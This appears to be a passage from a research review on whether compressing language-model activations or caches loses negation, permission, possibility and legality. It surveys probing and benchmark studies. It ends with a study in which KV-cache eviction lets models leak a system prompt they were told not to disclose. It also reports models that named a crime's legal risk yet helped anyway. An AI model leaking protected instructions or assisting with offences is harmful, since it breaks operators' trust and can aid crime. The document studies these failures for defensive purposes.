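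A projection that keeps only the direction **g** + **p** has the same problem, and a new probe can't fix it. Flipping the scores of negated sentences could help, but this requires knowing which sentences are negated, and the projection may have deleted that information too. Keeping both **g** and **p** avoids the problem because a probe along **g** has a gap of |**g**|² between true and false sentences, whether they are affirmative or negated.

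Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), proposed this two-dimensional picture to explain why earlier truth probes failed on sentences with "not". They found the two directions in models from the Llama and Gemma families. They report that a detector based on these directions identified lies in realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for a logistic regression probe.

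Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had already found that the relation changes from layer to layer. They used sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France" and their negations, and recorded the activation at the full stop. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for affirmative sentences was opposite to the direction for negated ones. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers, and then aligned in layers after that. In terms of the formula, **p** is longer than **g** at first, then they are equal in length, and finally **g** is longer.

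Marks and Tegmark suggest that a direction like **p** could represent close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China", which is true, and "Beijing is not in China", which is false. The probabilities that LLaMA-2-70B gave city sentences followed the same pattern, correlating positively with truth for affirmative sentences (0.85) and negatively for negated ones (−0.63). If Marks and Tegmark are right, the model hasn't yet computed in early layers whether a negated sentence is true, but a bottleneck there could still delete the "not" that later layers need to compute it.

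### When the general direction takes over

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) followed the change through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They evaluated probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random true sentence higher than a random false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfectly reversed probe gives 0.

From layer 4, probes trained on affirmative city sentences were almost perfect on new ones. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0. The information was still there, because anyone who knew that the sentences were negated could flip the scores and get nearly all of them right.

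Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained. At layer 7, the truth-by-polarity direction explained about 0.38 and the general direction about 0.1. If these shares are proportional to squared length, **p** was almost twice as long as **g**, close to the example above with gaps of 5 and −3. At layer 12, each direction explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the truth-by-polarity share was falling and the general share was larger. The affirmative probes began to work on negated sentences in the middle layers, as the formula predicts. A projection that is safe at layer 16 could therefore give reversed answers at layer 7 of the same model.

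The model matters as well as the layer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negations.

| Model | Topics on which the probes carried over to negated sentences |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

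Four types of probe gave similar results in all but the weakest models, so Bao and colleagues argue that the inconsistency lies in the language models themselves. More capable models seem to represent truth more consistently. But the test was lenient, since any AUC above 0.5 counted as success, and it used only one layer per model. For the 8B models, that was layer 12 or 13, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Those models might have passed on all six topics if tested a few layers later.

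Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested how much of the truth signal fits on a single axis in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The axis came from pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". It reached an AUC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts, while a probe on the full activation reached 0.989. Reducing an activation to one dimension can therefore lose very little of the truth signal when the material is uniform. Both sentences in every pair are affirmative, so this test does not cover negation. On a mixture of two datasets that included many obscure facts, the AUC fell to 0.638 for the single axis and only to 0.841 for the full probe.

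A separate experiment added negated sentences. An axis from affirmative sentences scored 0.981 on affirmative facts that Vicidomini had held out and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated ones. The truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences had a cosine similarity of −0.415, which gives an estimate of how strong **p** was. If the two directions are equally long,

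(|**g**|² − |**p**|²) ÷ (|**g**|² + |**p**|²) = −0.415

and **p** is about 1.6 times as long as **g**. This was at layer 14, about halfway through the model. In the larger Llama model, the general direction had caught up by layer 12 of 32. The data differ, so this is a loose comparison, but it fits the trend that Bao and colleagues found. A bottleneck that works in the middle of a large model may need testing again in a small one.

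### Sixty-four dimensions that control the answer

All these results come from reading activations. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) instead changed activations to test whether a model uses low-dimensional information about negation. They gave models one or three assumptions and a claim, and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or can't be determined. For example, "John did not visit PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false, but doesn't determine whether John visited PlaceB.

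Their hypothesis is that models solve this in two parts. Let *a* and *c* be 1 if the assumption and the claim are affirmative and −1 if they are negated, and let *m* be 1 if both describe the same event and 0 if they don't. The answer then depends on

*m* × *a* × *c*

where 1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means unknown. Two "nots" about the same event give (−1) × (−1) = 1, so the claim is true. The product *a* × *c* is the relative polarity, and *m* decides whether it counts.

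Unlike most tests in this area, this one requires the model to bind each "not" to the right event, because a "not" in an assumption about another event shouldn't change the answer. Qwen3-8B answered 98.9% of the three-assumption problems correctly and Phi-4 Mini Instruct 89.4%. Adding or removing a "not" in the relevant assumption shifted Qwen's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant one, and Phi-4's 15 times as much. Of the seven models screened, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B failed by answering "true" to almost everything.

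For each quantity, the team then trained a set **B** of 64 perpendicular directions and used it to copy part of one prompt's activation into another's:

new activation = **x** + **BB**ᵀ(**x**′ − **x**)

Here **x** is the activation that the team changed and **x**′ is the one it copied from. The formula is built like a low-rank projection, but it replaces 64 dimensions and leaves the rest unchanged. If those 64 dimensions carry the relative polarity, copying them from a prompt where the two sentences disagree should turn "true" into "false".

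Interventions on relative polarity succeeded in more than 99% of cases, both at the end of the claim and just before the answer. The separate polarities of the assumption and the claim were harder to isolate. Interventions on them succeeded 68–88% of the time at the end of the claim, but only 13–52% just before the answer. By that point, the models seem to have replaced the separate "nots" with a record of whether the two sentences agree. If a bottleneck there shows no trace of the original "not", the model may have discarded it before the bottleneck was applied.

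Relative polarity takes up very few dimensions. At the end of the claim, its best result changed by no more than 2.2 percentage points as the team varied the number of dimensions from 16 to 512. The team trained the directions on "did not", but they also worked at least 98% of the time with "never" and "failed to". A feature for negation words would probably miss "failed to".

On natural sentences from a standard inference benchmark, deleting the 64 dimensions reduced the effect of polarity on the model's preference by 81% in Phi-4 Mini and 56% in Qwen3-8B. Deleting 64 random dimensions reduced it by less than 3%. A projection could therefore remove much of polarity's effect by dropping these few dimensions, even if it kept nearly all the others.

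When an assumption matches the claim, agreement and "true" always go together, so the experiments don't establish whether the 64 dimensions represent relative polarity or a plain true-or-false decision. The directions also failed to carry over between contexts. Copying the same relative polarity from a prompt with no matching event should have left the answer unchanged, but the model kept its original answer in at most 13.5% of cases. And because the intervention leaves all the other dimensions in place, it doesn't show that a model could run on these 64 alone, or that PCA would select them.

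### Minimal pairs and ordinary text

Whether PCA finds such directions depends heavily on the sentences it gets. Take pairs of true and false sentences, half of them affirmative and half negated. The differences within pairs are **g** + **p** and **g** − **p**, and the principal components of these differences come from the average

½(**g** + **p**)(**g** + **p**)ᵀ + ½(**g** − **p**)(**g** − **p**)ᵀ = **gg**ᵀ + **pp**ᵀ

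The mixed terms cancel, so if **g** and **p** are perpendicular, they come out as separate components, with the longer one first. This happened in Vicidomini's experiment with mixed pairs, where the leading component had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the truth-by-polarity direction and only 0.157 with the general one, although the method had no information about which pairs were negated. Keeping only that component would preserve most of **p** and almost none of **g**.

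In ordinary text, negated sentences are much rarer. If they make up a share *r* of the pairs, the mixed terms no longer cancel, and the average gains an extra term:

(1 − 2*r*)(**gp**ᵀ + **pg**ᵀ)

Suppose *r* is 1%, and **g** and **p** again have lengths 1 and 2. The leading component now points almost exactly along **g** + **p**, the direction that reverses truth for negated sentences. The other component is needed to tell **g** from **p**, but its share of this variance falls from 20% to about 0.6%. A projection fitted to such data could easily keep the leading component and drop the other. It would then represent truth well for 99% of sentences and backwards for the rest, which would barely lower an average score.

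The two-component test in *How Language Models Process Negation* is weak evidence about PCA on ordinary text, partly because "not" is rare there and partly because ordinary text varies in many ways that minimal pairs hold fixed. Even with the uniform sentences that Marks and Tegmark used, the top components sometimes reflected the country named at the end of a sentence instead of whether the sentence was true. This happened when Marks and Tegmark recorded activations at the last word instead of the full stop. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth direction at layer 25 accounted for 17% of the total variance for affirmative city sentences and 14% for negated ones, but only 1% for simple sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", even though the right and wrong sums were still separable. Truth probably accounts for an even smaller share in text that mixes many topics.

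The wording around a statement can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. A projection fitted to bare statements may therefore remove the distinction between true and false when the same statements appear inside a question.

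This would be easy to check with the retained-energy formula. One would fit the projection to ordinary text, compute **g**, **p** and the negation direction from minimal pairs, and measure how much of each the projection retains. None of these studies did so. If **p** is longer than **g** and the projection retains only their sum, no linear probe on the compressed activations can correctly classify both affirmative and negated sentences as true or false.

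## Permission, possibility and legality compared with negation

Researchers have studied negation with probes, SAE features and projections, but most work on permission and legality uses only models' answers. Those answers can show whether uncompressed models already mishandle permission, and whether the mistakes look as if the model lacks the distinction or misuses it. The experiments didn't include a bottleneck, so they can't show how well a distinction survives one. Activations also provide some evidence about possibility and legality, though most of it concerns related properties.

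### "Should" and "should not"

The most alarming figures come from Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*. They gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas from fields such as medicine, finance and the military. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with four proposals, 30 times each:

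- He should rob the store.
- He should not rob the store.
- He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store.
- He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

Agreeing with an affirmative proposal counted as endorsing the robbery, and so did disagreeing with a negated one. A consistent model would therefore get about the same score on the first two proposals. Averaged over all 14 dilemmas, the scores were:

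| Proposal | Four small open models | US commercial models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| should act | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| should not act | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| should pursue the goal even if it means acting | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| should not pursue the goal if it means acting | 100% | 57% | 44% |

The small models, which have 1 to 4 billion parameters, disagreed with 77% of the "should not" proposals and 76% of the "should" proposals. A model that ignored the "not" would behave this way, but so would one that tends to answer "disagree" whatever it reads, so the 77% doesn't show that the models endorsed prohibited actions that often. The 100% is even harder to interpret, because the last proposal changes the goal and adds a condition as well as a negation. Many people would object to "He should not save his daughter" even though they oppose robbing a store.

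Rejecting both "should" and "should not" can also be consistent. If an act is optional, it is neither obligatory nor forbidden, so both proposals are false. But optional acts don't seem to explain these results. Two trained annotators read 198 responses, including the reasons the models gave, and only one response received the final label "permissible but not required".

Human annotators found that 39 of the 102 responses automatically scored as endorsements were not endorsements, and that 25 of those 39 opposed the action. By the human labels, models supported the action 34% of the time after "should", 26% after "should not" and 42% after the compound negation. Simple negation therefore reduced support modestly, whereas the small models' headline figure showed an increase.

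In 32% of the small models' labelled responses, the decision contradicted the reasoning that followed it, compared with 3–5% for the other two groups. A model that picks the answer favouring robbery and then argues against robbery has probably not lost the distinction. It may have failed to connect "disagree" with "should not", which would fit the account that models keep a distinction but use it wrongly.

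The problem also affects larger models. In the robbery dilemma, the US commercial models' score rose from 40% to 98% when "not" was added, although this is the uncorrected score. Grok 4.1's average swing across the four proposals was 20 points in a version that reasons before answering and 47 points in one that doesn't. Elkins and Chun seem to misread one of their examples, a military dilemma in which the small models scored 100% on both "should fire" and "should not fire". They describe this as ignoring the negation, but on their own scale, equal scores mean that the models agreed with the first and disagreed with the second, which is consistent.

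The audit is evidence that the model's opinions on what other people should do are unstable. None of the proposals gave the model an instruction, and none granted or refused permission, so the audit doesn't test whether an agent would obey "you may not share the file", or what happens when a system drops such an instruction from the model's working memory.

### Not required and required not

Permission depends on scope even more than plain negation does. In the deontic scheme, "not required to share" leaves a choice and "required not to share" is a ban. With "permitted", the positions are reversed:

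| Modal word | "Not" before it | "Not" after it |
|---|---|---|
| required | not required to share: a choice | required not to share: a ban |
| permitted | not permitted to share: a ban | permitted not to share: a choice |

If all four forms are equally common, neither the modal word nor the position of the "not" gives any information on its own about whether sharing is banned, but the combination does. Suppose an activation stores only these two features, each along its own direction. No linear probe can then separate bans from choices, because each kind occupies two diagonally opposite corners of a square. The model must compute the combination and store it separately before a linear probe can find it. A bottleneck could keep both features but lose the stored combination that marks a ban.

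The benchmark by Ozeki and colleagues includes inferences that depend on this, such as the invalid step from "You are not required to use the internet" to "You are not allowed to use the internet". GPT-4o, the best model they tested, did well on most of the standard patterns. It had the most trouble with the step from obligation to permission and with steps that add an "or", such as from "You may learn to sing" to "You may learn to sing or dance". The first of these failures may be partly due to wording. Given the premise that someone must look after their health, GPT-4o did not infer that they "can choose to" do so, because it interpreted that phrase, as many people would, to mean that doing so was optional.

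The benchmark also compares deontic problems with epistemic ones, such as inferring "The economy might not recover quickly" from "It is not certain that the economy will recover quickly". Without examples, all five models did better on the epistemic problems, by 3 to 13 percentage points:

| Model | Deontic, no examples | Epistemic, no examples | Deontic, with examples | Epistemic, with examples |
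|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 94% | 97% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81% | 85% | 87% | 85% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Phi-4 | 83% | 92% | 81% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 76% | 73% | 87% |

With one worked example per pattern, three of the five models did better on the deontic problems than on the epistemic ones. The comparison is also slightly biased against permission, because about a quarter of the deontic problems use "or" patterns with no epistemic counterpart, and standard deontic logic conflicts with ordinary intuition about these patterns. These results give little reason to think models handle permission worse than possibility in general.

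On longer arguments, negation more clearly caused errors. One pattern starts from "If Mia is a first-year student, then she must submit assignments" and "Mia is not a first-year student", and concludes that Mia is not required to submit them. This is invalid because she might have to submit them for another reason. GPT-4o did worse on patterns with negations like these than on patterns without them, whether or not the inference was valid. Some errors that appear to be about permission may therefore come from mishandling negation.

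### Answers that follow the words of a rule

A model can seem to recognise duties when it is only detecting words like "must". In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to sentences about everyday situations and asked models whether each sentence was deontic. GPT-4o labelled 2% of the original sentences as deontic and 98% of the altered ones. It also labelled 98% of sentences with negated forms such as "must not" as deontic. The other five models in that comparison each labelled between 54% and 96% of the sentences with an added duty word as deontic.

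GPT-4o's response to these words is partly reasonable, since a sentence with "must" usually does express a duty, and one with "must not" a duty to refrain. People reacted to the words too, but less. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), adding the words raised people's average rating of everyday sentences from 1.9 to 3.3, and GPT-4o's from 0.1 to 4.9. The reverse error, missing a duty when the sentence has no duty word, seems more worrying to me. For such sentences from a dataset about real duties, people gave an average rating of 3.1, while GPT-4o gave 0.3.

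A probe trained on sentences with and without "must" may not measure how well obligation survives compression, because it could just detect the word. A high retention ratio would then show only that the word had survived. The test set would need duties expressed without "must", and also uses of "must" that don't express duties, such as "She must be home by now".

The source of the training text could matter as well. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) compared stories that people and models wrote from the same 150 prompts, and found that GPT-4o used words of obligation about 30% as often as people did. If a feature for these words kept the same strength, it would be worth only about 30% as much to an SAE trained on text like GPT-4o's, under the frequency-times-squared-strength rule.

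Conditional rules combine permission and negation. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on the Wason selection task, a classic psychology puzzle. Each problem gives the model a rule and four cards, and the model must pick the two that could reveal a violation. For "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", the right cards are "blood" and "no gloves". Half of the 160 problems used deontic rules like this one, and the rest used arbitrary rules about letters and numbers.

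Every model did better on the deontic rules, by 5 to 45 percentage points depending on the model and prompt. People also do better on these rules. The strongest models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, got 99–100% of the deontic problems right, so duties themselves are not especially hard for them.

The errors of weaker models fit what psychologists call matching bias, which means picking the cards that the rule mentions and ignoring any "not". This can make a model look better at prohibitions than it is. Take two rules about an AI agent:

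- If the file is confidential, the agent must encrypt it.
- If the file is confidential, the agent must not share it.

A model that only matches words picks "confidential" and "encrypted" for the first rule, which is wrong because an unencrypted file would be the violation. For the second rule it picks "confidential" and "shared", which is right, but it gets there without using the word that makes the rule a prohibition. Llama-3.3-70B picked the card that would violate the second part of the rule 100% of the time when the rule named what was on that card, and 47.5% of the time when it didn't. The figures for gpt-oss-20b were 92.5% and 47.5%. For the strongest models, both were 100%.

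### Possible events and the word "might"

For possibility, there is good evidence from activations, but about a different property from the one that "may" and "might" express. It starts with a set of 70 phrases that Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote for a study of human judgement. Each phrase has endings that describe four kinds of event:

| Start of the phrase | Probable | Improbable | Impossible | Inconceivable |
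|---|---|---|---|---|
| chilling a drink using | ice | snow | fire | yesterday |
| baking a cake inside | an oven | an airfryer | a freezer | a sigh |
| washing your hair with | shampoo | detergent | a rainbow | applause |

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, turned these into sentences and ran them through models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. For each pair of categories, they subtracted the activations at the final full stop of one sentence in each minimal pair from those of the other, then averaged the differences. This average is a modal difference vector, built the same way as a negation direction. They chose the layer by cross-validation. They classified a new pair of sentences by checking which one lay further along the vector.

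In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors separated every pair of categories in three other datasets at least as well as the probability the model gave each sentence, and sometimes much better. Smaller models gave mixed results. The vectors also distinguished "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words. Detecting individual words wouldn't be enough to do that, so the activations must reflect who did what.

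As model size, layer depth and training increased, models first separated inconceivable events from the rest. They then distinguished probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Compression might remove these distinctions in the reverse order, but nobody has tested that.

The vectors also matched people's uncertainty about borderline cases. In this example, a simple classifier used projections onto the vectors in Gemma-2-9B to estimate how many people would call an event possible:

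| Someone is about to … | From modal difference vectors | From sentence probability | People who said "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

Lepori and colleagues included a baseline close to a low-rank projection. They computed the top three principal components of activations from ordinary Wikipedia text and, for each pair of categories, chose the one that separated the pair best. On average, these components separated the categories less well than the modal difference vectors, though they did about as well on one set of misleading sentences, such as "The scientific research was funded by the microscope". Classifiers that combined several component projections also predicted people's judgements less well. This suggests that much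 of the information about plausibility lies outside the largest directions of variation. But three components is an extremely tight bottleneck, and a projection onto 32 or 100 might keep most of that information.

None of this shows whether compression preserves the meaning of "might". "She shared the file" and "She may have shared the file" describe the same ordinary event and would presumably both count as probable, but the speaker commits to it less strongly in the second. "Someone might have baked a cake inside a sigh" contains "might" and is still inconceivable. A bottleneck could therefore preserve plausibility and still represent every guess as a fact. The closest evidence on the words themselves is the earlier finding that a classifier needed fewer embedding dimensions to detect "could be" than "not".

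### Legal factors in full activations and SAE features

The best evidence about law inside models comes from *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026). Zhang and Ashley looked for 26 factors that legal experts have defined for US trade secret disputes. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that favours one side. For example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement and weaker if the plaintiff told outsiders about the product.

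Zhang and Ashley had a language model write short passages that express these factors, and had two other models check the labels. Human review confirmed 217 of 220 labels. The final collection had 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without. They ran the passages through three small models, averaged the activations over each passage, and trained a linear probe for each factor. At the best of three layers, the probe for every factor in every model had an AUC of at least 0.998.

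They then replaced the full activation with one or five features from published SAEs, chosen on the training passages. These are the average AUCs at the middle layer:

| Input to the classifier | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random features | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| One chosen feature | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Five chosen features | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

Using one feature instead of the full activation therefore lowers the score by about 0.05, and using five lowers it by a little over 0.01. Given a passage with the factor and one without it, the full activation puts them in the wrong order at most about once in 500 tries, five features about once in 75, and one feature about once in 20. One of the hardest factors was whether the defendant had used materials that were under confidentiality restrictions. A single feature reached only 0.86–0.91 on it,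 and five reached about 0.97. This is one of the factors closest to permission, but one example doesn't establish a pattern.

The scores probably overstate how much legal meaning the features carry. A classifier that saw only words and word pairs also scored almost perfectly, so the probes may have relied on typical wording. Zhang and Ashley make the same point and suggest testing on passages that change the legal facts but keep the wording similar.

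High averages can also hide the confusions that matter here. Two of the factors differ in the same way as "may have" and "did": one is that a competitor *could* work out the secret by taking the product apart, and the other is that the defendant actually did so. In Qwen3-1.7B, the best single feature for both was the same one, with AUCs of 0.958 and 0.951. Passages about the mere possibility make up only about 3.5% of the negative examples for the second factor. If the feature ordered those at random and got everything else right, it would lose

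0.5 × 0.035 ≈ 0.018

and still score 0.98. A score of 0.951 is therefore compatible with complete confusion between "could" and "did".

The probe on the full activation can make this error far less often. With an AUC of at least 0.998, it must rank "did" above "could" more than 90% of the time, even if all its mistakes are of this kind. A very short sparse description may therefore lose a distinction that the full activation keeps. This is inferred from averages, but Zhang and Ashley's existing passages are enough to check it. In the other two models, the two factors had different best features.

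The same problem affects negation. For example, one factor is that the plaintiff took security measures, and another is that it took none. Their separate scores don't show how well a feature distinguishes between the two factors.

All these classifiers read feature strengths directly, so the study doesn't give a retention ratio for the SAE's reconstruction. Choosing five features for a known factor is also much easier than making a general summary without knowing which factor will matter.

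### From factors to legality

The outcome of a case depends on how the court weighs the factors under the relevant law. A judge might find that the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement, which favours the plaintiff, and that the plaintiff took no security measures, which favours the defendant. A model could represent all 26 factors perfectly and still have no representation of "unlawful".

A licensed casino in Nevada can legally run a roulette table, but running the same table in Utah would be illegal because the state bans gambling. A description limited to the wheel, the players and the money could be the same in both states, so it would not show whether the game was legal.

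If every illegal example used to test a legality probe were set in Utah, the probe could succeed by recognising Utah. The examples should cover at least two places, with some acts legal only in the first and others legal only in the second. *CrossLex* (2026) could be a starting point. It covers 55 legal issues under the laws of China, California and Germany, and its wrong answers include rules from another jurisdiction. So far it tests only models' answers, not their internal representations.

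Models don't always identify which law applies. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that the jurisdiction a chatbot assumes for a user depends on the language of the question, and that a fluent, plausible answer can rest on the wrong jurisdiction. Some evidence suggests that models can infer local law from context. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a model simulated the behaviour of people in several countries. For one country with lenient laws on prostitution, the simulated rate was about the same whether the researchers left punishment unspecified or set it to the lowest level. This is a single comparison, and the result may reflect what the model learned about local customs as much as what it learned about the law.

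*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) uses datasets on Chinese, US and Swiss law to search for neurons specific to legal reasoning as a subject. This is different from searching for neurons that represent whether a given act is lawful.

Behavioural tests show that applying real rules is hard, but they don't isolate the reason. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. A typical tax problem has about 6,100 tokens of statute and 80 tokens of facts, and the task is to calculate how much someone owes. On a subset chosen for difficulty, the best score on tax calculations was 44%, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way because there were only 35 problems. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, the best score was about 47 out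 of 100 on a measure that weighs both answers equally.

A follow-up suggests that finding the right rule is a large part of the difficulty. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) put the statute in a file that models could search with ordinary software tools. GPT-5.2 rose from 30% to 60% on the hard tax problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%. The tools could also do arithmetic, which may explain some of the gain. Weaker models got worse, with Qwen3.5-35B falling from 34% to 11%. These systems are well behind the best current ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. But GPT-5.2's score doubled when it could search the statute, so it probably wasn't failing because it couldn't tell a duty from a permission.

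Helping with a crime doesn't prove that a model missed its illegality, either. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, wrote 5,747 requests for help with 269 types of offence, based on Chinese and US court cases. Another language model judged whether each answer avoided giving help and whether it correctly named the legal risk. These are some of the results for the Chinese cases:

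| Model | Avoided helping | Named the legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 74.2% |

Llama usually avoided helping but almost never named the offence, so its refusals are weak evidence that it had identified one. DeepSeek-R1 named the legal risk more often than it avoided helping, so at least 3.6% of its answers must have named the risk and helped anyway. In those cases the model had the information about legality but didn't act on it.

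### How the evidence compares

None of these results shows that permission, possibility or legality is more fragile than negation under compression. I still expect specific permissions and inferred legal statuses to disappear before a plain "not", because they are rarer and the model has to combine several pieces of information to represent them. This prediction follows from the rarity account, but most of the experiments that could confirm it are missing, as the table shows.

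| Distinction | Full activations | Sparse features | Low-rank projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Probes detect it perfectly in the middle layers of several models (Nguyen and colleagues) | Single features mark it reliably in three models (Nguyen and colleagues). Gap: how much the reconstruction keeps | Two components are enough when fitted to minimal pairs (Zhou and colleagues). Gap: components fitted to ordinary text |
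| Permission: allowed or forbidden | Gap: only answers tested | Gap | Gap |
| Possibility: "may", "might", "could" | Classifiers detect "could be" in sentence embeddings. "Could" and "did" seem separable in one legal example (Zhang and Ashley) | The same feature is best for "could" and "did" in one of three models (Zhang and Ashley). Gap: matched pairs | 1 to 16 chosen embedding dimensions are enough for "could be". Gap: principal components |
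| Plausibility of an event, a neighbouring property | Modal difference vectors separate four categories in models with at least 2 billion parameters (Lepori and colleagues) | Gap | The best of three top components usually does worse than a modal difference vector (Lepori and colleagues) |
| Legal factors, a neighbouring property | AUC of at least 0.998 for all 26 (Zhang and Ashley) | Average AUC of about 0.95 with one feature and 0.99 with five (Zhang and Ashley) | Gap |
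| Legality: lawful or unlawful | Gap: only answers tested | Gap | Gap |

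## Instructions lost from compressed caches and denials lost in fine-tuning

Engineers routinely compress a model's cache, the stored activations it uses while generating text. After compression, the model sometimes stops following a prohibition in the prompt but still follows other instructions. Denials can also be lost when researchers fine-tune a model on documents that call a claim false. Neither procedure uses an SAE or a projection built for interpretability, so how far these results apply to those methods depends on what each procedure or method removes.

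### What a key-value cache stores

At each layer, a language model turns every token's activation into two vectors, a key and a value. A new token also has a query vector, which the model compares with all the earlier keys. The better a key matches, the more of its value the model adds to the new token's activation. Earlier keys and values don't change, so the model saves them in a key-value cache (KV cache) instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token and can take up a lot of memory.

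*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) lists the main ways to shrink it. Eviction deletes the keys and values of some tokens, quantization stores each number less precisely, merging combines entries, and low-rank methods store fewer numbers per token. The low-rank kind is very close to a projection. As *BELT* (2026) describes it, the method replaces the matrix that produces the keys with the product of two thinner ones:

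**W** ≈ **W**(down) **W**(up)

The cache then holds only the *r* numbers in **xW**(down) for each activation **x**, so later tokens can't use any information lost in that projection. The published tests on prohibitions seem to use eviction and quantization rather than projection.

Eviction is a looser match because it deletes some tokens' cache entries entirely and leaves the rest unchanged. A deleted token can still have an effect, because the model has often processed the whole prompt before the deletion. If information from "not" has already reached the entry for "reveal", deleting the entry for "not" may do little harm.

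### When "do not reveal" stops working

Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested eviction on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They compared five rules for choosing which tokens to keep:

- StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones.
- H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention.
- TOVA keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the last token.
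- SnapKV keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the last few tokens.
- K-Norm keeps the tokens with the shortest key vectors.

The prompts came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. As compression increased, some kinds of instruction failed much sooner than others. With StreamingLLM, Llama almost always followed instructions about language under light compression, even in prompts with several instructions, but soon stopped as compression increased. Difficulty explains part of the difference between kinds, since some also failed sooner than others in prompts with a single instruction. But the order of failure changed earlier when a prompt had several instructions, which suggests that the instructions were also competing for space in the cache.

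The team then built system prompts, the standing instructions that a company puts ahead of a user's messages. Each had two parts. The defence was an instruction not to disclose the prompt and to answer "I can't assist with that request" if anyone asked. The directive contained ordinary IFEval instructions. Unlike the moral dilemmas about what someone "should not" do, the defence contains a prohibition that the model itself is supposed to obey.

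The team compressed only the system prompt. It then either gave the model a task that the directive covered or asked it to repeat all its instructions, and measured how much of the directive's wording the response contained. With the defence placed first, the models generally followed the directive well even at high compression, but they leaked much more of it. Leakage rose particularly sharply with StreamingLLM. At very high compression, leakage fell again because the model had lost the text it would have leaked. Low leakage alone therefore does not show that the prohibition survived.

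### Position, discard rule or meaning

Swapping the two parts changed the result a great deal. With the defence last, the models soon stopped following the directive, though the reversal was incomplete and varied with the rule and the model. Position matters for StreamingLLM because it keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, regardless of content. If the defence comes first, each part has 100 tokens, and the cache has room for half the total, keeping the first 4 tokens and the last 96 preserves 4% of the defence and 96% of the directive.

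Chen, Geh and colleagues think H2O and SnapKV also keep more of the later instruction, because tokens tend to attend to their neighbours. TOVA is an exception, since it tended to keep more of the defence whichever instruction came first. The team speculates that commanding language attracts attention. If so, the meaning of a prohibition can help it survive compression.

K-Norm came closest to discarding equal shares of both parts but performed badly on both tests. Keeping half of an instruction helps little if the important words are discarded.

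The team tried two remedies that use the same amount of memory. Fair eviction gives each part a share of the cache in proportion to its length, which in the example would keep 51 tokens of the defence and 49 of the directive. Whitelisting protects one phrase of the defence, from "do not disclose" to the end of the scripted refusal. The team scored each remedy by averaging the gain in directive accuracy and the reduction in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1, with 40–70% of the cache discarded:

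| Discard rule | Fair eviction, Llama3 / Qwen2.5 | Whitelisting, Llama3 / Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | +0.22 / +0.18 | +0.20 / +0.17 |
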